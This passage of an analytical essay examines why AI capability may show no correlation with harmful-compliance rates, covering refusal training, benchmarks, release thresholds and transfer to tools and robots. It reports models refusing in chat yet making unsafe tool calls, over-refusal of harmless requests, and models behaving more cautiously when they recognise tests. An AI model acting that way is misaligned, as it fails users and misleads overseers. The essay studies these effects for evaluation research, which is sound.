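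A combined score can also stay flat while its parts change. In *Olmo 3*, the WildJailbreak score averages the share of harmful prompts the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. Between the first stage of post-training and the finished 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 80.9% to 69.1%, but answers to harmless ones rose from 88.1% to 98.0%, so the average only fell from 84.5 to 83.6. If a developer held this average constant across models, capability could still affect harmful compliance, as long as unnecessary refusals changed by the same amount in the opposite direction.

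### What system cards show

Harmful compliance rose with capability in Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable frontier model to date. According to *Section 8*, part of a third-party summary of the system card, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, against 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Its harmful compliance rate was about three times as high, at 2.16% against 0.73%. It also refused fewer harmless requests, 0.06% against 0.71%. This looks more like a move along a trade-off between harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals than training to a fixed rate.

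But Anthropic had also changed the test. Nearly all of the increase came from a new category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. A developer can't train to a target on prompts it hasn't yet written, so the rate may have risen only because this category was added too late to guide training.

Developers have good reasons to replace their tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. Anthropic added harder, experimental sets of harmful and harmless requests to its system card for Opus 4.6. But each replacement starts a new series of results, and a target on the old prompts is a poor guide to the rate on the new ones.

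Anthropic usually compares a model with its predecessor. It described Opus 4.8 as generally as good as or better than Opus 4.7 on harmful requests and related areas, and called Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6. If the company requires each model to be about as safe as the last one, harmful compliance will change little from one release to the next, but small increases can add up. Ten releases that each raise it by half a point would raise it by 5 points in total.

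Anthropic responds to bad results, but sometimes trains against them only in the next model. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with some regressions in how they discussed suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of these by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives in the claude.ai app, and planned to address them in training for future models. The uncorrected model's scores therefore remain in the record. Changing the system prompt also lowers harmful compliance in the app without further refusal training.

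Model releases also show a tradeoff between refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in tests of its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that it was adjusting Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity classifiers to block fewer harmless requests.

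OpenAI's results on cyber jailbreaks don't look like a fixed target either, since Astra refused far more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI has also changed what its safety training rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that the company used for GPT-5. Its earlier models earned rewards for correctly refusing or complying. Under the new method, the reward is

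r = h × s

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. An answer that clearly breaks the policy has s = 0 and earns nothing, however useful it is. A refusal can still score well if it offers the user a safe alternative.

The paper's example is a question about the circuit needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3, trained with the earlier method, answered in full when the question sounded technical and refused when the same question sounded malicious. GPT-5 withheld the details from the technical version and suggested safety standards and other help instead.

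This reward doesn't hold harmful compliance at a fixed rate. Suppose a model can give either a safe general answer, with h = 0.4 and s = 1, or a borderline one with s = 0.5. The safe answer gets a reward of 0.4. If a weak model's borderline answer has h = 0.6, its reward is 0.3, so the safe answer is better. If a stronger model can write a borderline answer with h = 0.9, the reward is 0.45, and training will favour it. R would then rise with capability if the judge counts borderline answers as harmful. Clear violations would get no reward at any level of capability.

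Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of one model with the same amount of safety training, one by each method. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. So the amount of training, T, doesn't determine its effect on harmful compliance. When a developer changes method between models, as OpenAI did between o3 and GPT-5, a single T no longer describes both. The new method also made the remaining failures less severe, which R doesn't measure.

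### Homogeneity within and between developers

Steel's homogeneity condition is that little else disturbs the strengths of the effects. It holds much better for training within one company than for road safety, because a developer can rerun the same code on the same data and measure the result as often as it likes.

Scores for two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models fit this picture. These are averages over the six development safety tests in *Olmo 3*, for the versions that reason before answering, and higher is safer:

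| Generation | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 68.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 82.9 | 82.7 |

Within each generation, the larger model scored over 3 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but safety hardly differed. Between generations, safety rose by about 14 points. A researcher who looked at only one generation would find no association between capability and safety.

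Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, could explain this agreement without a refusal target. Olmo 3's developers attribute the smaller Qwen 3 models' strength on knowledge tests to distillation, which could pass on the large model's refusals too. Some of the agreement is also luck, because scores on individual tests differ by up to 8 points in opposite directions, and these differences offset each other.

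Models can still differ after identical post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers gave the same post-training to model branches that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining, and a small gap in capability remained.

There is much less reason to expect different developers to train to the same refusal target. *Olmo 3* reports safety averages from 30.3 to 82.9 for reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Developers also differ widely in how they balance refusing harmful prompts against answering harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Olmo 3.1 Think refused 71.7% and answered 92.3%. Ulurmak and Kurban add that organisations use different judges, test different attacks and allow different numbers of attempts. Once a developer releases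 a model's parameters, anyone can train the refusals out, as someone did with the Llama 3 model that Xue and colleagues used.

Outside testers also differ in how they score refusals. When Fable 5 declines a request, it sometimes passes it to Opus 4.8 to answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis included these substitute answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

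### Where to expect cancellation

Exact cancellation is plausible when an algorithm or a researcher adjusts each model against the same prompts until it reaches the same score. Constrained methods such as Safe RLHF could do this for average cost (a measure of harmfulness) if a developer used the same threshold for models of different capability.

Near cancellation is more likely among successive models from one developer if it keeps the same test set, compares each model with the last and corrects regressions before release. Anthropic makes these comparisons, but it also changes its tests and leaves some corrections for later models. We can therefore reasonably suspect, but not assume, near cancellation in a short run of its releases. Neither kind of cancellation is likely in a pooled sample of models from many developers, because no common process pushes the effects towards balance.

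For most commercial models, a published compliance rate doesn't show whether the developer required a particular rate before release, how much refusal training each model got, or whether the developer rejected earlier versions because of their scores. The disclosure that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* recommends would show which tests guided development, but a researcher would still need to know the amounts of refusal training to estimate the direct effect of capability.

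## Other reasons for a missing correlation

Capability and harmful compliance can also look unrelated when no developer trains to a refusal target. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general capability with how safely they behaved as agents and found a correlation of about 0.10. It concluded that capability is largely decoupled from safety. Cancellation could produce a correlation this low, and so could a real absence of any effect. A correlation can also be close to zero because more capable models are better at spotting harmful requests, nearly every model scores close to 0%, developers withhold the models that score badly, or the test includes too few models or prompts.

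### No effect

If capability has no effect on harmful compliance, changing C doesn't change R, whether or not the developer responds. In the linear equations, γ is zero and so is either α or β. Refusal training lowers R, so α must be the one that is zero. Stronger models therefore get no more refusal training than weaker ones. If five models all score 2% after the same refusal training, that training can't have cancelled an effect of capability.

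Data cannot prove that an effect is exactly zero, but if it is, the estimate should stay near zero for each developer and each set of prompts as the margin of error shrinks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 41 models from 12 organisations resisted jailbreaks, and measured capability with two tests of knowledge. Among the six organisations with at least four models, the correlation between capability and safety was positive for some and negative for others. A pooled correlation near zero could therefore be an average of opposite effects, though with so few models per organisation the differences may be due to chance.

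### Better recognition of harmful requests

If more capable models are better at recognising harmful requests, this could offset the extra compliance that comes from following instructions better, even with no change to refusal training.

Models show some restraint before refusal training begins. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied three base models, which had only learned to predict text. They refused 16%, 35% and 48% of the harmful requests in the BeaverTails dataset. The researchers then switched off the parameters they had identified as responsible, under 1% of each model. Refusals on BeaverTails fell to zero, and the harmful compliance rate on HarmBench rose from 33–48% to 88–91%. Nobody had tuned this restraint to reach a particular score. But all three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the restraint grows with capability.

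*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers varied how much one model, GPT-oss-120b, reasoned about requests whose harmful purpose it had to infer. Because this was a single model, its refusal training was the same throughout. On the shortest prompts, safe responses rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. At low effort, most unsafe responses happened because the model didn't recognise the purpose as harmful. But longer reasoning isn't the same as greater capability, and the researchers note that it may also affect how the model applies its safety policy.

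Larger models often recognise harmful intent better too. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning identified the user's intent before turning to a safer answer. In the DeepSeek-R1 series, this share rose from 29% in the smallest model to 67% in the largest, while the average risk score of the answers fell from 68 to 23 on a 100-point scale. In the Qwen3 series, the share rose from 41% in the smallest model to 93% in one with 30 billion parameters, then fell to 71% in the largest. The average risk score fell from 65 to 3, then rose to 21. Gao and colleagues attribute this reversal to very capable models tending to help with everything. They didn't hold refusal training fixed, so differences in training could also explain it.

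*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) gives evidence of an effect in the opposite direction. Strengthening a model's reasoning, through prompts or further training, made the model more responsive to malicious requests.

The two effects can balance by accident. Suppose each unit of capability adds 3 points to R through better instruction following, and better recognition removes 1 point on openly harmful prompts and 5 on disguised ones. R then rises by 2 points per unit on the openly harmful prompts and falls by 2 on the disguised ones. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, R is flat overall.

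Splitting the prompts into open and disguised ones would reveal these effects, but holding refusal training fixed wouldn't, because neither effect depends on T. The measure-zero argument is also stronger here than against a refusal target, since nobody adjusts one effect to match the other. With 60% open prompts instead of 50%, for example, R would rise by 0.4 points per unit of capability.

A researcher could also measure how often models recognise harmful intent, as Gao and colleagues did, and compare models that recognise it equally often. If the two effects had been offsetting each other, the more capable of these models would comply more.

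### Floor effects

R can't fall below 0%. When nearly every model is close to that limit, R varies too little to show a clear correlation with capability or any other variable.

In the earlier example, R = 8 × 2^(C − T). If all five models get 12 units of refusal training, their true rates rise with capability from about 0.004% to 0.06%, a sixteenfold increase. But on a benchmark of 500 prompts, there is a 55% chance that none of the five gives a harmful answer. The benchmark would then show no correlation because the models refuse its prompts too easily. Training wouldn't have cancelled the effect of capability, since every model got the same amount.

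Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with a well-known role-play jailbreak. Of the 22 models they tested, 11 refused every request. When they averaged the results over three jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. Averaging also raised the capability-adjusted correlation with AgentHarm, a separate test in which agents receive harmful tasks, from 0.50 to 0.72.

Harder prompts don't always reveal differences between models. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), the leading models had violation rates near zero on direct requests, and jailbreaks made the differences much larger. But the Claude models' rates stayed very low even under jailbreaks, so there could still be no visible correlation between capability and harmful compliance among those models alone.

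Refusals of harmless requests can still change when harmful compliance is too low to fall much further. Hasan and Biswas found this on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.62% to 8.61%. The later model may have had more refusal training, with little effect on harmful compliance because it was already so low.

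Ulurmak and Kurban point out that scores can also bunch together away from the end of the scale. Five models that score 2% on 500 prompts have each given ten harmful answers, so their rates could have fallen further. A refusal target, unlike a floor effect, can explain why they all stopped at 2%.

### Release thresholds

A developer might give all its models similar refusal training and release only those whose harmful compliance rate is below some limit. Outside researchers then see only the released models. That rate depends on capability, refusal training and many other differences between models, so a very capable model will usually be released only if something else kept its rate low.

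Universities have the same problem when they evaluate their entry requirements, because they have exam results only for the students they admitted. In *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, McManus, Dewberry and colleagues (2013) analysed 57 correlations between selection measures and the later results of British medical students. The average correlation was 0.17 among admitted students and an estimated 0.45 among all applicants, although the correction behind the second figure also adjusts for unreliable tests and for the many applicants who already had top marks. In their example, every student at a medical school has three A grades at A-level. Grades there couldn't correlate with later results, but this wouldn't mean that an applicant with three E grades would do just as well.

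Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, which the psychologist Thorndike devised. Rearranging it gives the correlation in the selected group:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation between C and R across all models, and u is the standard deviation of R among the released models divided by its standard deviation among all models. Suppose that r is 0.6, that both variables are normally distributed, and that developers release only models whose R is more than one standard deviation below the mean. Then u is 0.446 and r′ is 0.32. Other thresholds give these results:

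| Models released | Share of all models | Correlation among released models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 0.60 |
| R below the mean | 50% | 0.41 |
| R more than 1 standard deviation below the mean | 16% | 0.32 |
| R more than 2 standard deviations below the mean | 2% | 0.25 |

A threshold alone therefore weakens the correlation without removing it. The formula gives zero only if r was already zero or every released model has the same R. However, the weaker correlation is much harder to detect. A researcher needs about 20 models for an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.6, and about 75 for a correlation of 0.32.

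Selection can also make it look as if the developer had compensated for capability. Suppose that refusal training is unrelated to capability across all models and has a correlation of −0.6 with R. Among the 16% of models that pass, the two then have a correlation of about 0.4, because very capable models seldom pass without a lot of refusal training. In the same way, the surviving animals in Weinberger's example were mostly those whose heating and cooling happened to match. So to show that a developer gave more capable models more refusal training, a researcher needs training records for the rejected models as well as the released ones.

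If those records aren't available, prompts that played no part in the release decision can help. Suppose harmful compliance on a second prompt set correlates 0.6 with capability and 0.5 with R on the release benchmark. Among the released models, its correlation with capability would then be 0.48, compared with 0.32 on the release benchmark. The spread of the original scores can also help, because a release threshold leaves no released model above the limit, whereas a developer who aims at a target will usually have some models above it and some below.

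### Too few models

Even when nothing masks an effect, a study can miss it by testing too few models or giving each model too few prompts.

Wang and colleagues calculated that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.62, so they describe one of their own null results as "not evidence of none". Small samples can also produce correlations by chance. Among the first seven models they tested, two safety measures had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with all 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

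Adding models also changed their result for capability. The correlation between capability and safety under jailbreaks was 0.08 across 21 models, which could easily be mistaken for no effect. Across 41 models it was 0.34 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60), meaning more capable models were somewhat safer in the larger sample. The difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

A correlation can miss significance because the sample is small. *HarmProfile* (2026) compares models' general capability with the harmful content they produced. Capability had a significant correlation of 0.55 with the variety of that content and a non-significant correlation of 0.35 with its harmfulness (p = 0.149). *HarmProfile* suggests that safety training may partly suppress harmfulness but do less to reduce variety. However, a correlation of 0.35 with that p-value implies a sample of about 18 models, which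 gives a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.70. That interval includes both zero and 0.55, so the study can't show that capability affects the two measures differently.

Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other, so 18 models provide less information than 18 independent cases. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the correlation was 0.02, but removing one developer's models could change it to as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

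### Too few prompts

The number of prompts determines how precisely a researcher knows each model's rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of several benchmarks, meaning their chance of detecting a real difference. If one model complies with 1% of harmful prompts and another with 0.5%, AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference, and HarmBench, with 400, has an 18.7% chance. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

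Statistical power is low because the expected counts are small. On AdvBench, the two models would give 5.2 and 2.6 harmful answers on average. The difference of 2.6 answers is smaller than the gap's standard deviation from chance alone, which is about 2.8.

A researcher can still learn a lot about a single model from the same 520 prompts. If the model's true rate of harmful answers were 1%, it would have only a 0.5% chance of giving none across all 520. A result of zero harmful answers puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate with 95% confidence, because a model with exactly that rate would produce this result 5% of the time.

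Comparing two models is harder than putting an upper bound on one model's rate, because a comparison has to allow for chance in both results and detect a gap that may be smaller than either rate. If none of the five models in a series complied with any AdvBench prompt, we could be 95% confident that all five rates were below 0.88%. The net effect of capability across the series would then be less than 0.88 percentage points. The direct effect could still be large, since refusal training might be holding all five rates down.

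Finding no harmful answers on a benchmark is less informative when harmful answers are rarer. A model whose true rate of harmful answers is 0.1% has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark, which Kaur found to be quite unlike ordinary users' questions.

These calculations treat every prompt as a separate trial. In practice, many benchmarks contain groups of prompts that come from one template or paraphrase each other. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect:

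1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. With groups of 25, they are worth about 153. In the extreme case, a model always treats all ten versions of a prompt alike. The benchmark then amounts to 52 trials, and a clean result bounds the rate at only 5.6%.

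Sampling several answers to one prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur describes a test of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew at least one response that counted as harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the resulting 1,640 responses were not independent trials. Anthropic also did not report how many of them were harmful, so nobody can work out the rate per response, which matters more to users.

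### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts when a researcher compares models with equal refusal training, uses different prompts or collects more data.

| Explanation | Training held fixed | Different prompts | Larger sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation by refusal training | R rises with capability | A correlation may appear | An exact cancellation stays at zero; a near one shows a small effect |
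| No effect | R stays flat | R stays flat | R stays flat, with a smaller margin of error |
| Better recognition of harm | R stays flat on the same prompts | R rises with capability on open prompts and falls on disguised ones | A small effect usually appears, because an exact balance is unlikely |
| Floor effect | R stays flat if training is heavy and rises if it is light | Harder prompts can show the effect | More prompts can show the effect; more models at the floor add little |
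| Release threshold | The full effect appears only if rejected models are included | The correlation is stronger on prompts that didn't decide release | The weakened correlation becomes detectable |
| Test too weak | The result stays uncertain | The result stays uncertain unless the effect is larger on the new prompts | The effect appears |

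## Whether the cancellation carries over to other prompts

The amount of refusal training (T) needed to bring harmful compliance down to 2% on the training benchmark (D) also affects a model's answers to every other prompt. Even if that training offsets the effect of capability (C) on harmful compliance in D, the effect may still appear in a second prompt set (D′) that was not used to decide when to stop training.

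### The condition for transfer

Let the harmful compliance rates on the two sets be

R = r₀ + aC − bT

R′ = r₀′ + a′C − b′T

where a and a′ are the direct effects of capability on each set, and b and b′ are the reductions from each unit of refusal training. A developer who holds R at r* sets

T = (r₀ − r*)/b + (a/b)C

so each unit of capability brings a/b units of training. Substituting this into the equation for R′ gives the net effect of capability on D′:

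a′ − ab′/b

The net effect of capability on D′ is zero only if a′/b′ = a/b. The ratio a/b is the amount of refusal training needed to offset one unit of capability on D, so the cancellation carries over only if the same amount offsets it on D′. If training has no effect on D′, b′ is zero and capability has its full direct effect there.

In the earlier worked example, R = 10 + 4C − 2T and the developer ends up with T = 4 + 2C. The last three columns show what happens on three possible second prompt sets.

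| C | T | R on D | R′ = 10 + 4C − T | R′ = 10 + C − T | R′ = 10 + 2C − T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 2% | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 8 | 2% | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 10 | 2% | 12% | 3% | 6% |
| 4 | 12 | 2% | 14% | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 14 | 2% | 16% | 1% | 6% |

If R′ = 10 + 4C − T, training is half as effective as on D, so harmful compliance doubles from the weakest model to the strongest. If R′ = 10 + C − T, each unit of capability adds 1 point while the extra training removes 2, so stronger models look safer. If R′ = 10 + 2C − T, both effects are half their size on D, so their ratio is unchanged and R′ stays at 6%.

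The rate of harmful compliance can be much higher on D′ than on D even if the cancellation carries over, because the cancellation concerns only how the rate changes with capability.

The developer could train against D′ as well, but usually can't meet both targets by adjusting only the amount of training. Holding 10 + 4C − T at 8% requires T = 2 + 4C, which would reduce R on D to zero from the second model onwards. Meeting both would require two kinds of training with different effects, such as one for chat and one for tool use.

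If the effects aren't linear, we can plot capability on one axis and training on the other, and draw contour lines through points with equal R. A target rule keeps all of a developer's models on one contour. R′ is constant across those models only if that line is also a contour of R′ over the range of capability they cover.

### Why the measure-zero argument regains its force

The measure-zero argument fails on D because the developer's rule makes training depend on a and b, but not on a′ and b′. If the four coefficients vary continuously in the way Steel requires, the combinations with a′/b′ = a/b form a surface with no volume, so exact cancellation on D′ has probability zero.

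The cancellation does carry over when the two sets of prompts share a mechanism. Suppose that capability and training affect compliance on both sets only through one general tendency to comply, h = aC − bT, with R = r₀ + h and R′ = r₀′ + kh. Then a′ = ka and b′ = kb, so a′/b′ equals a/b whatever the value of k. The flat 6% column is the case k = ½. Holding R constant also holds h constant, so anything else that depends only on h stays constant too. The coefficients no longer vary independently, so Steel's condition fails again.

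Near cancellation on D′ is easier to get. If b′ is 2 and R′ starts at 2%, a ratio of 2.25 instead of 2 would raise R′ by 2 points across the five models, which is about the margin of error on 500 prompts. So the difference could be too small to detect with an ordinary benchmark even if the mechanism isn't wholly shared, but the two ratios would have to agree to within roughly an eighth.

Whether the cancellation carries over therefore depends mostly on what refusal training teaches. The training may change how a model responds to harmful requests in general, or only how it responds to prompts like those in training. Most of the available studies compare rates of harmful compliance on two kinds of test rather than the effect of capability on each, so they provide only indirect evidence.

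### Public and hidden versions of the same test

The closest D′ to a benchmark is another sample from the same pool of prompts. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the AILuminate benchmark, which MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium, built this way. MLCommons randomly drew a practice set for developers and a confidential official set for grading from one pool. Each set contains 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts to rotate into the official set and to watch for overfitting, and it may exclude developers who tune a model to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics.

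Because of the random draw, a′ and b′ should equal a and b apart from sampling error, and cancellation on the practice set should carry over to the official one. Training on the practice prompts themselves is the main thing that could break the match. If a model learned those particular prompts, b would be larger than b′, and official rates would rise with capability while practice rates stayed flat. For a model near 2% on both sets, a gap of more than about 0.35 points would be hard to attribute to chance if the prompts were independent. Ghosh and colleagues left scores out of their report, so it doesn't show whether such gaps exist.

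Google DeepMind is piloting another way to keep test questions hidden. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a model that has seen the questions to a student who peeked at the exam. Hiding the questions addresses memorisation, but testing on a hidden set drawn from the same pool can't show how a model responds to other kinds of prompts.

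Models can do much worse on new prompts of a different kind. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which are classifiers that flag harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts but only 33.8% of 145 that the researchers wrote themselves. The paper suggests severe overfitting. However, the published prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones could only be judged in context, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The test also didn't measure harmful compliance, because guard models classify prompts rather than answer them.

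A model can also behave worse on a published prompt than on rewordings of it. The Aithos Foundation's *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* took a well-known scenario that tempts a model into insider trading, generated 200 versions with the same meaning but different lengths, and ran each version 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 never assisted with the trading. A Llama 3 model assisted in over 85% of runs on the original prompt and 1% of runs on shorter versions.

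The foundation suspects that newer models learned the published scenario in training. But violations were also common on rewordings of about the original length, so length may explain much of the pattern. Either way, Llama's rate depended heavily on wording that left the request unchanged, so it is hard to believe that the model has a single general tendency to comply. Such a tendency is much more plausible for Claude Sonnet 4, but that model never failed, so there are no failures to check for a shared cause.

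### From chat to tools

Agents can do harm by calling tools, such as functions that send money or open patient records. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to these calls. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with 384 harmful ones per model in each setting. They used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or lacked an approval.

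The second and third columns below are their results, and the last follows from them by arithmetic.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

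Every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on the others, by between 4 and 25 points. We would expect this if refusals in the two settings partly share a mechanism, though some requests may just be more blatant and draw more refusals in both. The link is too weak to predict one rate from the other. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls on more than twice as many of the requests it had refused.

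The tool versions included instructions on which functions to use, so the wording changed along with the tools. Gupta and colleagues therefore can't attribute the gap to tool access alone.

A model can also have a low rate of unsafe calls because it rarely uses tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. This is a reason to expect a′ to differ from a. In chat, a weak model can comply by writing a paragraph, but in a tool task it also has to produce a working call, so capability may add more to harmful compliance there. Comparing the five models doesn't test this, because they come from five developers and differ in much besides capability.

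Larger commercial models show the same split. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) analysed 17,420 runs, many with adversarial requests, of six models in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and employment. They counted how often a model refused in writing but also made a forbidden tool call. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with such a call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With instructions to check that each action was authorised, the figures for the six models ranged from 1% to 31%.

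GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the cautious system prompt and in 16% with the encouraging one. A business that builds a product on a model writes its own system prompt, so D′ can differ from D even when users ask the same questions.

### From chat to robots

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models in a setting further from the usual benchmarks, using five unsafe tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused between 18% and 25% of requests, depending on the type of control.

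Even with a list that identified the can, models directing the arms never refused the burner task, while models planning in text refused it in 51 of 70 samples. On a physical robot, six models refused 18% of 612 trials when they directed the position of the grippers, almost the same rate as in simulation.

Models could refuse less often here even if refusal training kept its effect. In the transcripts, models mistook objects for something harmless, or named them correctly without working out the danger. In the equation for R′, such failures could raise r₀′, reduce b′ or do both, and comparing rates can't show which. There were also only five tasks, each with one wording.

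Two of OpenAI's models illustrate how the relationship can change. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all of the text requests and GPT-6 Sol refused 76%, but neither refused any of their 201 trials on the physical robot. The 24-point difference in text disappeared on the robot because refusal rates could not fall below zero.

### Refusal training that carries over

An experiment that changes the amount of refusal training gives more direct evidence on b′. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. They then gave each model a web-retrieval tool and 296 other harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page, and measured how often it called the tool.

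| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% |

These three models still used the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests, so the training had not simply taught them to avoid it. b′ is clearly above zero for all three. The other four runs are harder to interpret because two models stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one produced garbled calls, and one called the tool noticeably less often for harmless requests.

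The size of the effect also varied threefold between models that got the same training. Nawal and colleagues ran each model only once, so some of that variation may be chance. Even knowing b′ would not be enough to check the transfer condition, because the condition also depends on how much the same training lowers harmful compliance in chat and on the two direct effects of capability.

A model can also comply without calling the tool. Before this training, Mistral-7B called the tool on 7.8% of harmful requests, but it answered many of the others harmfully from memory, so its overall rate of harmful responses was 67.2%. A D′ that counted only tool calls would have made Mistral-7B look like the safest of the seven models.

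Training a model to reason from written policies might produce a more general tendency to refuse. Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's method, in which a model first answers safety-related prompts that include the relevant policy. The developers record its reasoning and answers, then train on both with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the policy and apply it. A policy covers every request in its category, however the user words it, so a model that actually applies the policy should use the same mechanism for prompts inside and outside the benchmark.

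OpenAI's controlled comparison of safe-completions with refusal training used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic instead of a standard benchmark, so the gains on requests with both harmless and harmful uses appeared on the kind of prompts users send. However, OpenAI had already used written policies to train o1 and o3 to refuse, so the comparison tests the new objective more than the policies.

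It also shows how a change of method can affect D′ without affecting D. A developer whose benchmark contained only openly malicious requests would have seen little difference between the two versions, though they behaved differently on ambiguous requests. If the developer had switched methods partway through a series of models, compliance on ambiguous requests could have fallen as capability rose, while the benchmark score stayed flat.

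### Benchmark prompts and ordinary use

The most important D′ is the set of prompts people send after release. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using the words in each prompt and a neural network's representation of its meaning.

| Comparison | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
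| --- | --- | --- |
| Within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between the benchmarks and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Prompts in the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary user queries. By two other measures, the benchmarks were about as different from each other as from those queries, so testing on both is not equivalent to testing on ordinary use.

A list of harmful requests would naturally differ from everyday questions, most of which are about homework, code or recipes. It matters more whether the benchmark resembles the requests of people who intend harm, and Kaur makes no claim about that. It could resemble them even if it differs greatly from ordinary use, but there is no large public collection of misuse attempts to check it against.

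Similar text doesn't guarantee that training will have a similar effect either. The versions of the insider-trading prompt had the same meaning but very different violation rates. The fine-tuned models' refusals also transferred from chat to tool calls, which look nothing like chat. The transfer condition depends on a′/b′, which similarity scores don't measure.

Deployed models also receive many kinds of prompt, so opposite effects can balance, as they did for the open and disguised prompts earlier. If a third of harmful requests behave like 10 + 4C − T in the worked example and two thirds like 10 + C − T, the overall compliance rate stays at 6%, but the model complies with a larger share of the first kind of request at each release.

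### Models that recognise tests

D and D′ can differ even when every prompt is the same. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that models can sometimes recognise evaluation prompts as tests. If a model behaves more cautiously when it does, refusal training has a larger effect on D than in deployment.

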